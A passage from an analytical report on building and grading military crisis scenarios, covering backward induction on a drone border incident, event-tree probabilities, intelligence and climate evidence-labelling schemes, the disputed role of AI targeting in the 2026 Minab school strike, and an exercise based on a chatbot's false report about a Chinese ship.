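The same paper contains a border incident but does not specify its cause, so the faulty drone can fill the gap. State A retaliates or shows restraint, then State B escalates or withdraws, which gives four endings. Pitz and Ferraz rate each from 0 to 10 for harm, for how far each state achieves its aims, and for legitimacy, which is what the mediator cares about. They then combine the ratings:

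- State A's score = its aims − 0.5 × harm
- State B's score = its aims − 0.3 × harm
- The mediator's score = legitimacy − harm

| Ending | Harm | A's aims | B's aims | Legitimacy | A's score | B's score | Mediator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retaliates, B escalates | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.3 | −7 |
| A retaliates, B withdraws | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3 |
| A shows restraint, B escalates | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | −1 | 6.2 | −3 |
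| A shows restraint, B withdraws | 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 8 |

Backward induction solves a tree by starting with the last decision and working towards the first. Pitz and Ferraz demonstrate it on a different tree, but the scores here are enough to apply it. If State A has retaliated, State B gets 1.3 from escalating and 1.1 from withdrawing, so it escalates. If State A has shown restraint, State B gets 6.2 from escalating and 4.7 from withdrawing, so it also escalates. State A can work this out in advance. Since State B will escalate either way, State A gets −0.5 from retaliating and −1 from showing restraint, so it retaliates.

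The crisis therefore ends in retaliation and escalation, although both states and the mediator would be better off with restraint and withdrawal. The states cannot reach that better outcome, even though neither misreads the other, because State B would gain by escalating if State A showed restraint, and State A knows this.

After retaliation, State B prefers escalation to withdrawal by only 0.2 points. If the weight it puts on harm rose from 0.3 to just over a third, it would withdraw instead. But this would not lead to restraint, because State A would then get 6.5 from retaliating and have an even stronger reason to do it.

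The mediator could do better if it could take two points from State B for escalating, but only when State A had shown restraint. State B would then withdraw after restraint and escalate after retaliation, so State A would choose restraint, scoring 5.5 rather than −0.5. If the penalty always applied, State B would withdraw whatever State A did, and State A would retaliate, scoring 6.5 rather than 5.5. The scores are made up, so this isn't evidence about a real border, but it gives a planner who had assumed that every penalty for escalation would calm the crisis a reason to doubt it.

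### The most rational path and the most likely path

Backward induction selects what Pitz and Ferraz call the "most rational path". If the tree contains chance events, the analyst must first assume how each one turns out. The word "rational" can mislead. Nakamura and Okada explain in a note that it means only that actors follow their own preferences, which may be foolish or cruel.

The calculation also assumes that State A knows what State B prefers. When State A doesn't know, Pitz and Ferraz use probabilities. If State A thinks State B is 80 per cent likely to withdraw after restraint, retaliation is the better choice only if State B is at least 67 per cent likely to withdraw after retaliation.

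To find the "most likely path", the analyst estimates the probability of each branch, multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the path with the highest result. The calculation does not use preferences. In the paper's illustration, steps with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.56. If those were the chances of restraint by State A and then withdrawal by State B, perhaps estimated from past border incidents, the most likely path would be peaceful, even though the most rational path ended in escalation.

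Pitz and Ferraz interpret such a gap as a sign of misperception, escalation pressure or an actor's inability to make a believable promise. But the analyst may simply have got the preferences wrong. If states in State B's position usually withdraw, they may care about something the scores omit, such as trade.

The most likely path through a branching scenario can start with a less likely branch, so analysts can't find it by picking the most likely branch at each step. Suppose the first step has two branches, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The 0.6 branch then splits evenly in two, so each of its paths has a probability of 0.3. The 0.4 branch leads to a step with a probability of 0.9, so that path has a probability of 0.36 and is the most likely.

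### Multiplying along a path

Engineers use the same arithmetic in event trees, which *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) describes as sequences of events linked by conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. For the drone, a designer might estimate:

- a 0.5 chance that a drone malfunctions and destroys the post during a month of tension
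- a 0.4 chance, if it does, that State A's cabinet believes the attack was deliberate
- a 0.3 chance, if the cabinet believes that, that State A retaliates
- a 0.5 chance, if it retaliates in that belief, that State B escalates

The path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent, although no single step looks remote. People who read the path as a detailed story may well think it is more likely. Doubling the third figure to 0.6 doubles the path's probability to 0.06. The designer must then lower the probability of the other branch, in which State A holds back, from 0.7 to 0.4, because the probabilities at each branching point must add up to 1.

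The total probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the separate paths that lead to it. In another path to escalation, the drone malfunctions (0.5), and State A's cabinet might accept that it did (0.6) but retaliate anyway to satisfy an angry public (0.1), after which State B escalates (0.5). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.015. Adding the 0.03 for the other path gives a 0.045 chance of escalation by either path.

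The accuracy of the results depends on the estimates. If each of the four figures in the first path could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.07.

Nuclear engineers learned this from a 1970s study of the risk of a major reactor accident, led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Nuclear News (2021), he planned to calculate and combine the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says that limited data made the results uncertain, but that the study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid the uncertainty. A later review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". Rasmussen had a growing body of operating data, but nobody has such data on how cabinets respond to faulty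 drones, so a figure like 0.045 is best used to compare paths within the tree.

### What a tree shows without probabilities

A tree can be useful even if the designer doesn't estimate any probabilities. Both drone paths to escalation require a malfunction, retaliation by State A and escalation by State B, but only one requires the cabinet to misread the attack. A hotline that always convinced State A of the truth would therefore block that path but not the other. Drones that could not fire without an operator's approval would block both, unless the malfunction also affected the approval system or the operator approved the strike by mistake.

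A planner who was counting on the hotline can now see that the plan depends on the assumption that State A would retaliate only if it misread the attack. The tree does not show whether that assumption is true.

Estimates can then give a rough idea of how much the hotline would help. It removes the first path, but the cabinets that would have misread the attack now believe the truth, and some of those will retaliate too. This raises the second path from 0.015 to 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the hotline cuts the total risk by a little under half. The cut would be two thirds if the second path stayed at 0.015.

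### Options that nobody listed

Any claim that a change would "block" an outcome covers only the paths in the tree. A third objection is that real actors create options nobody listed. Instead of retaliating or showing restraint, State A could capture one of State B's drones and publish its software, or jam every drone along the border without firing a shot. Backward induction compares only the options the designer has entered, so it cannot select either move.

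Designers cannot find every missing option by thinking harder. In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things that* (2020), the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He thought games differed from solitary analysis because another player may do something the analyst never thought of. He also discussed the Cuban missile crisis, in which even whether to call the American naval action a "blockade" or a "quarantine" was significant. A tree that offered President Kennedy only "attack" and "accept the missiles" would have omitted the naval action he chose.

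A designer can use games to find branches missing from a scenario tree. Players on opposing sides start from the tree's opening state and may attempt anything, and the designer adds a branch whenever they do something the tree doesn't include. The new branches are still limited to what those players try, and officers from one country may all overlook an option that would be obvious to officers from a neighboring country.

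### Branches written by language models

Language models can now also write the branches. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a dispute over nitrogen pollution from Dutch farms. The system collected papers and news, then created five characters, including a farmers' representative, an environmental scientist and the agriculture minister. In each round, the characters gave their views and the minister decided on a policy. Three "expert" agents then analysed the effects over the next five years, and another agent wrote two possible futures that differed in how one large uncertainty turned out. The three rounds covered 2026 to 2041.

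The designer still influences such a system, though the influence is harder to see. The system identified several uncertainties in each round but offered only two branches, then picked one at random unless a user chose. The main story and an alternative that branched off from 2031 both ended in managed stability because of which branches were selected; the rejected ones included a total collapse of government. The characters also had fixed roles and spoke in turn, with the minister last, so nobody could respond to a decision until the next five-year round. This is a limitation for modeling a border crisis, where the response to a decision is usually what the planner most wants to see.

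Zeng and colleagues used a second language model to review the output. Their guidance describes the results as "scenario inference, not probability estimates" and warns against mistaking a coherent story for a reliable prediction. Checking the system against history is difficult, because when a model is asked to start from 2019, its training data may already include what followed.

They see the small number of branches as specific to the demonstration and propose generating many more in parallel. Software would group the results and sample a few from each group, giving extra weight to the worst cases when a decision calls for it. Human experts would then audit the sample. This could recover some of the rare disasters that pruning removes, but only if the model generates them.

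## Labelling how strong the evidence is

A scenario mixes facts with guesses, and a fluent writer, human or machine, can make both sound equally well supported. The submarine scenario by Pruet and colleagues combines a fact that is easy to check, the United States' plan for twelve Columbia-class boats, with a tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing that has not been observed. An evidence label shows how much support a claim has. Intelligence officers, climate scientists and doctors have all devised such labels, but they do not all label the same thing.

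### Four things a label can measure

Suppose an informant in State B's drone programme tells State A that the patrol drones automatically open fire whenever they lose radio contact. State A's analysts could label the source's reliability based on the informant's record. If nine of the informant's last ten reports proved right, the source is reliable, though this report could still be wrong.

They could also label how credible the item is, meaning how well the claim fits what they already know. If State A has captured a drone and found such a firing mode in its software, the claim is credible even if the informant often lies.

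The analysts then combine the informant's story with the rest of the evidence and reach a judgement, such as "State B has fielded drones that can fire without an operator's approval." Their confidence in that judgement depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

Likelihood applies to an event, such as one of these drones firing on a border post within the next year. The analysts could be almost certain about the software and still think such an attack unlikely, because the drones seldom lose contact.

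People easily confuse confidence with likelihood. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst might also give a 50 per cent chance that State A's cabinet would believe a hotline call from State B, but only because the analyst has no idea, and even a little new evidence would change that estimate.

### The main schemes

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a code that rates each piece of raw intelligence with a letter for its source and a number for its content. NATO still uses a version of the code, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied in experiments with intelligence analysts.

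| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The drone informant's story might get a B2. An F or a 6 means there is too little information to judge the source or the claim, so neither is the worst grade. A new informant, for example, gets an F for having no record but may turn out to be excellent.

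American intelligence agencies use another scheme for the judgements that analysts draw from such reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive gives a percentage range for each of seven likelihood terms. A second set of terms, from "remote" to "nearly certain", covers the same ranges, and ODNI discourages analysts from mixing the two sets.

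The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also has seven likelihood terms, but they cover different ranges.

| US intelligence term | Range | Nearest IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
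| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with an 85 per cent chance "very likely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call it only "likely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A planner who uses one of these terms should name the scale it comes from or give the percentage range instead.

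The two bodies also treat confidence differently. IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. ODNI expects analysts to explain their confidence, but its directive does not define confidence levels, so one agency's "moderate confidence" may be another's "low".

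ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" might multiply the two or treat them as the same thing. Under the rule, State A's analysts would write: "State B's drones are unlikely (20–45 per cent) to fire on a post this year. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one informant."

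Kelly and colleagues think the agencies go too far in treating likelihood and confidence as independent. They argue that if analysts put an event at 99 per cent, the true figure can't be much higher, which leaves too little room for error to fit with "low confidence". This is a fair point about figures close to 0 or 100, but in the middle of the scale the same likelihood can go with any level of confidence, as the coin and hotline examples show.

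Writers of medical treatment guidelines use a scheme called GRADE to rate the whole body of evidence about an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then mark the evidence down for bias in the studies, inconsistent or imprecise results, signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished, or indirectness, meaning that the studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. They can mark observational evidence up, for example if the effect is very large.

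### Which parts suit events that have not happened

The Admiralty code rates the reliability of a source and the credibility of an item of information. A future event, such as State A's cabinet retaliating next year, has neither, so every step after the start of the border scenario would get an F6, the rating for cases where reliability and credibility can't be judged. The code is still useful for the starting state, where a designer may rely on reports about existing drones.

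ODNI's rules on assumptions suit hypothetical events better than its likelihood terms do. Analysts must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills a gap in the information. They must also explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgement. A designer who did this for each branch of a scenario would have most of an assumption register.

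The IPCC's separate ratings for evidence and agreement are useful where several studies bear on a step. If the question is whether a reviewing officer would reject a false report, a planner learns more from "limited evidence, low agreement" than from "moderate confidence". The IPCC's likelihood terms are less useful, because the IPCC uses them only when it has enough evidence to put a range on the uncertainty. Calling it "unlikely" that a cabinet would misread a faulty drone makes a guess look like a calculated probability.

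The most useful idea in GRADE is indirectness, since nearly all evidence about nuclear crises is indirect. For example, the students and military analysts in the studies of confirmation bias were not in a crisis. Evidence from a randomised wargame of the kind Rautenbach sketches would start at "high" and drop at least one level, because the players know that nobody will die. GRADE's starting levels fit less well, because the best evidence about a real military accident is usually an investigation of that one accident, which is neither a trial nor a study of many cases.

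### How people use the labels

The Admiralty code works as intended only if raters judge the source (the letter) and the item (the number) separately, and the evidence suggests that they often don't. Kelly and colleagues cite research from 1968 in which raters mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. Research from 1978 suggests that raters let the letter influence their choice of number, but not the reverse. Matching pairs can be correct, because reliable sources should supply true items more often. But if a rater gives every item from a trusted source a 1, the number adds no information, and a reader who treats it as separate confirmation counts the source's reliability twice.

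The people who receive the codes are also inconsistent. In 1975 the researcher Michael Samet showed American army captains reports of an attack on two camps, each report with its own code, and asked which camp was more likely to face attack. Later he asked them to give a probability for each code. A captain who had picked a camp with an A3 report over one with a C1 report should have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of the cases, the captain's answers contradicted each other or were ambiguous.

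Kelly and colleagues ran two larger experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw codes with no report attached. Using sliders from 0 to 100, they rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy an item with each code would be and how likely they would be to use it.

Both scales affected the ratings, but how much each one counted depended on the question. Analysts rated A5, an improbable claim from an excellent source, above E1, a confirmed claim from a bad source, when asked how trustworthy each item was. The same analysts rated E1 higher when asked how likely each was to be accurate. So if a planner marks a claim "trustworthy", readers will tend to think about who said it, even if the planner meant that other evidence supports it.

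The participants also answered some questions twice so that the researchers could see how steady their ratings were. Mandel and colleagues had reported in 2023 that ratings were steadier for matching codes such as A1 than for clashing ones such as A5. Kelly and colleagues, who include Mandel, used a different formula for the error and found the steadiest ratings for codes with a moderate mismatch, such as A3. When they applied the new formula to the 2023 data, the earlier pattern disappeared there too. The old formula tended to give smaller errors to ratings near the ends of the scale, where ratings of A1 and E5 fall, while the new one mildly penalises such ratings. Kelly and colleagues now consider the question open, and neither result is a sound basis for a labelling rule.

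Analysts and members of the public gave broadly similar answers, which is some reason to doubt that training will fix the problem. However, only 62 per cent of the analysts said they knew the scales, and real reports include details that might help an expert more than a beginner.

Words for probability cause similar trouble. In 1951, American intelligence officers agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase. By his account in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

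Readers can misjudge probability terms even when the terms have fixed definitions. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability each one conveyed. The answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. A planner who reads that nuclear use is "very unlikely" may therefore imagine a larger chance than the writer meant. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, readers came closer to the intended meaning and told the terms apart better. The range adds only a few characters, so there is little reason to leave it out.

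ODNI's rule that probability and confidence should be stated in separate sentences may not stop readers from connecting the two. Kelly and colleagues report that in work by Irwin and Mandel, both analysts and non-experts treated them as related.

Even the people who check whether analysts follow the directive have trouble agreeing. In one experiment, 15 trained raters scored 64 analytical reports against its standards, and their individual scores were still not reliable. So a label that one person assigns alone deserves some suspicion, whatever scheme it comes from.

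### A scenario study that graded its own evidence

In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) scored whole scenarios instead of single claims. The study, finished in August 2026, examined whether 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia gave a complete, accountable answer when AI did something new. The same method could test a defence ministry's rules.

The 15 scenarios covered five activities, each at three levels of AI autonomy. At the first level AI assists a person, at the second a person delegates a task to it, and at the third it acts largely by itself. In one series, AI privately helps a student follow a lecture, then attends class in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal. Applying the scenarios to five universities produced 75 cases, 25 at each level. The documents contained a complete answer in 16 cases at the first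 level, four at the second and none at the third.

To keep the scenarios realistic, Poudyal backed them with 27 sources on what AI can do or may soon do. Each scenario then had to pass a screen with eight criteria:

- its evidence base
- how far ahead it looked
- its relevance to higher education
- how distinct it was from the others
- its focus on governance
- whether it continued the escalation in its series
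- whether its view of the future was disciplined
- whether the universities' documents could apply to it

Each scenario earned 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion. To be retained, it needed at least 12 of 16 points and no zeros. All 15 retained scenarios scored 15 or 16.

The retained scenarios all scored 15 or 16, so a reader can learn very little from their scores. A scenario with no zeros can pass with 163 different patterns of ones and twos, but only nine of those patterns add up to 15 or 16. The retained scenarios would also have passed with a mark of 15, so the pass mark made no difference among them. The one-point gap between the best and the worst is also too small to rank them.

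The scores may be high because the scenarios are good. But Poudyal wrote and scored them alone, and may have written them to fit the criteria. The criteria may also be so lenient that almost any sensible scenario would do well. Poudyal does not report how many scenarios failed the screen, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. To Poudyal's credit, he describes the screen as a check on "protocol conformity, not external or predictive validation".

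The total also hides how strong a scenario's evidence is, which a planner would most want to know. Evidence is only one of the eight criteria, so a scenario with middling evidence could still score 15 if it did well on the others, such as relevance and distinctness. Oddly, Poudyal rejects this kind of averaging when judging the universities, arguing that a strong principle cannot make up for the lack of anyone with authority to decide. Relevance can't make up for weak evidence in a scenario either.

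Readers would learn more from the screen if Poudyal published the scores of any rejected scenarios and had a second person score every scenario. Poudyal could also test the criteria by including a few deliberately bad scenarios. If a scenario in which a chatbot became vice-chancellor next month scored 14, the criteria would be too lenient.

None of this overturns the main finding. If a university's public documents do not specify who decides when an AI agent represents a student, that gap exists however unlikely the scenario is. The evidence for the scenario matters when the university decides how urgently to fill the gap.

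### Documented, reported, inferred, speculative

A score for a whole scenario can hide one weak step, so it is better to label steps. The worked exercise about a Chinese ship applies four labels to a whole tree. They are illustrative and have no official standing. From strongest to weakest, they are:

- **Documented:** a reader can check the claim against a primary record, such as a law, a dataset or a statement on the record.
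- **Reported:** a journalist or organisation makes the claim on the word of people, or on the strength of papers, that the reader can't check.
- **Inferred:** someone has reasoned their way to the claim from documented or reported facts, and a reader can follow the reasoning.
- **Speculative:** the claim is possible, but little beyond its plausibility supports it.

General Cotton's assurance to Congress about human control is documented, but the record shows only that he gave it. The claim about 20-second checks of Lavender targets counts as reported because it rests on the accounts of unnamed officers. The claim that a naval data link will probably include AI is an inference by Saltini and colleagues, and the claim of a tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing is speculative.

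These labels describe the evidence for a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a drone has destroyed a border post, the claim that someone launched it is only inferred but nearly certain, while a reported claim can easily be false. The labels also combine the source and the item in a single scale, which leaves fewer choices for two raters to disagree about but loses some of what the Admiralty code records. "Reported" covers both a careful investigation and a thin rumour, so a designer should add a few words on where the claim came from.

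The designer labels each step separately, and a well-sourced opening never raises the label of a later step. Suppose a scenario opens with a real, documented drone programme, border dispute and treaty, and then has a cabinet mistake a malfunction for an attack; the cabinet's mistake is still speculative. This rule is hard to follow because a story that begins with solid facts feels well researched all the way through.

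Repeated reports from one source count as one piece of evidence, however many documents they appear in. Part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on repeated reports from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of working on biological weapons.

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a planner thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an official would be four times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. One official's report raises the chance that the claim is true to 80 per cent. Reports from three officials with separate knowledge would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or over 98 per cent. Three newspapers quoting the same official leave the chance at 80 per cent. A planner who counted the newspapers as three separate sources would put the risk of error at less than 2 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

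### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Minab's prosecutor gave the same total in April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), while the news agency Bloomberg counted 123 children. The American broadcaster KEYT relays Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults. There is no serious doubt that many children died, but each exact number should be labelled "reported".

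The claim that American forces were responsible first rested on accounts of a preliminary Pentagon investigation. The New York Times published one in March. The Washington Post confirmed it with two sources of its own, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also carried. The Post's sources are further evidence that the investigation had pointed to the United States, but they add much less to the case that the investigators were right, because both newspapers were reporting on the same investigation. DeCamp writes that by mid-October the Trump administration had still not admitted carrying out the attack.

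AI's role is harder to settle. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. A day later, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) covered the same unreleased review, and its summary also mentions cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Its headline presents one of several reported causes as an official accusation. In October, DeCamp repeated a similar Bloomberg account, and in November, O'Connor cited press reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

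As far as the four articles show, the finding that blames AI comes from a single review that the public can't read, so it counts as one source rather than four. The origin of a report can also be hard to trace. The technology site The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with revealing faults in the military's target databases, but also says that Bloomberg had asked the responsible agency for comment, so the newspaper had probably printed a Bloomberg story.

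*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a conflicting account. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the human analysts who build target lists years ahead. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, and public listings mentioned it, but the analysts missed these signs or failed to record them. Albergotti adds that the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably already on a list.

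Much of this account is inferred. It often uses words such as "likely" and "would have" because several interviewees described how the military normally chooses targets, not what happened with this one. It also appeared in March, and according to KEYT, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, did not receive the findings of an independent investigation until April. The later accounts draw on more investigation, but only second-hand. Both versions deserve the same label for their evidence on the role of AI.

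Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems used in the war largely did what they were programmed to do. Palantir, which makes the Maven system, could likewise answer that its software was not at fault. The company would have an interest in saying so, though it may have seen records that journalists have not. That answer and the press accounts of over-reliance could both be true, because Maven could have displayed an out-of-date target as designed and officers could have trusted it too much. The two would conflict directly if the review had found a defect in the software, but the published accounts do not report that it did.

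The military's use of Maven in the campaign is well established. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told a Palantir conference in March that Maven had combined sensor data into one picture of the battlefield and suggested courses of action. This evidence does not show what Maven did with the Minab target, and under the rule about well-sourced starts, it can't strengthen the claim about that target.

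| Claim | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon investigated an attack on the school | Documented | Public statement by the head of Central Command |
| American forces carried it out | Reported | Unnamed officials, through several outlets |
| The targeting data were out of date | Reported | Unnamed officials describing the investigation |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Reported, disputed | Accounts of one unreleased review |
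| The target came from a list made in advance | Inferred | Former officials' knowledge of normal practice |
| AI would probably have noticed the school | Inferred | Albergotti's reasoning from the images and public listings |

Another rater might well call the last claim speculative, since nobody has shown how the military's image software would have handled that site. Such disagreements are one reason to print the basis for each label next to it.

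On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had yet to release the official findings. The head of Central Command had said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An official later told KEYT that the report was delayed by the need to look further into failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had told colleagues the report would stay private until after the elections of 3 November.

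If the Pentagon publishes the report, it will document what its investigators concluded, but that won't show they were right. The Pentagon was investigating itself, and both the government and its supplier have something to lose.

A scenario designer can use the Minab case even while AI's role in it is disputed. According to both the accounts that blame AI and the one that blames human analysts, people approved the target on old information. This bears directly on the assumption that human review stops errors, so a branch in which an officer approves an out-of-date target could cite Minab as a reported precedent. If the designer adds that the officer approved the target because an AI system had recommended it, that step needs its own label, and Minab can support it only as a disputed report.

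## A worked exercise: the false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report with a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and US forces made plans to intercept the ship. CNN based the story on four unnamed sources.

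Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, relays CNN's account of how the error arose. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up the answer in the usual format of an intelligence report and sent it out.

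CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official suggested that the distinction matters little, calling the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

### Who found the error, and when

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, credits officials who looked more closely at the underlying intelligence with catching the error. They did so only shortly before the planned operation, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits the analyst with finding that AI had generated the report. This is probably a mistake in summarising CNN, since the analyst had used the chatbot and should already have known.

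By then the operation was well advanced. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. The other two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post. So although the story has four sources, each of these details comes from two of them.

No published account names the officials or explains why they looked again. This is the most important gap in the story. The military can rely on a second look next time if a rule required someone to reread the evidence before every boarding, but not if it was just lucky that one officer had a doubt.

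The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Coverage over the following days contains no official confirmation, denial or correction.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an investigation. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wrote to Hegseth at the Pentagon and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access. Their letter cites public reports, so it shows that they took the story seriously but adds no evidence that the story is true. They wrote cautiously of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a false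 statement that a model made up. They also wrote that the Pacific command distributed the faulty intelligence, whereas in Mehta's account it supplied only the original reporting.

Some later versions make stronger claims than CNN's. In CNN's version, one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes those words to CNN's "sources". In a newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted, the planned boarding became a "military strike". A designer who worked from these versions would start the scenario from a more violent event that appeared better supported.

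### The exercise

The exercise below is an illustration written for this report. No armed force has played it, and its probabilities are invented. It tests the assumption that human review stops a false AI output before anyone uses force. Boarding the ship with armed personnel without China's consent counts as force.

The exercise begins after the chatbot has told the analyst that the cargo is nuclear. The exercise treats this as false, although in the real case only one source called the report entirely false and CNN never learned what the ship was carrying. The analyst wants to warn commanders quickly. The commanders are more afraid of letting a nuclear shipment through than of sending out aircraft unnecessarily. China's leaders want to protect their country's shipping without fighting the United States.

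The tree has four branch points. The evidence labels, from strongest to weakest, are documented, reported, inferred and speculative. For the first three branch points, the label applies to what happened in the spring.

| Branch point | Condition | Evidence label | Source | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst checks the output | The analyst compares the chatbot's answer with the original intelligence and corrects it before sending the report | Inferred: this failed | CNN's account that the false report circulated | The draft cites an original document for each claim about the cargo |
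| Other commands seek independent confirmation | Before forces start preparing, a command that receives the report obtains evidence that did not pass through the chatbot | Inferred: this failed | CNN's account that preparations went ahead | A command asks Hawaii for the original reporting |
| Officials find the error before interception | After preparations start but before anyone boards, officials reread the intelligence and call off the operation | Reported: this held | CNN's unnamed sources | A commander delays the boarding to ask how the analyst identified the cargo |
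| China responds to a boarding | Force, if Chinese forces fire on the Americans or try to retake the ship within 72 hours; restraint, if they do neither | Speculative | None, because nobody boarded the ship | Chinese warships change course towards the ship |

The first label is "inferred" because no account reports that the analyst skipped the check. The analyst may have checked and missed the error, perhaps because the manifest was ambiguous. A rule requiring the check would help if the analyst had skipped it, but an analyst who had misread an ambiguous manifest would need a colleague who knows shipping or nuclear equipment.

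Many more people will soon face this first branch point. Under the AI strategy it announced in January 2026, the Pentagon aims to give its three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office describes agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to run their technology on classified networks.

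At the second branch point, the other commands had some opportunity to ask questions. The original reporting came from Hawaii, the analyst worked for Special Operations Command, and the ship was in Central Command's area. But Ynet notes that decision-makers are used to treating a report in the standard format as reliable. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable and reliable, yet the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. An officer reading the report might not have known there was anything unusual to verify.

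The conditions for the second and third branch points differ only in timing. If a command had asked for confirmation on the first day but received the answer only after the aircraft were in the air, that would count as a late discovery. Whoever asked early would still deserve some of the credit, which is another reason to find out what prompted the closer look.

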